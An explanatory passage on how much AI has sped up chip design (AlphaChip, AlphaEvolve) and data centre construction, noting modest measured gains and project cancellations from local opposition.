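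AI has helped design chips, but the measured gains are small. Google has used its AlphaChip software to lay out parts of several generations of TPU, though outside researchers have disputed how much better it is than earlier tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had simplified a circuit for an upcoming TPU and recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. Whitfill and Wu mention that the same agent cut the training time of language models by 1%. If efficiency triples every year, it improves by 1% every three or four days, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was minor. Chips with better designs also take years to reach data centres in large numbers.

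There is much less evidence that AI speeds up construction. In 2025 the grid operator PJM and Google announced a plan to use AI to process requests for grid connections faster. This could reduce the time spent on paperwork, but AI can't yet train electricians or build a substation. The growth of AI has also made some data centres harder to build. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.
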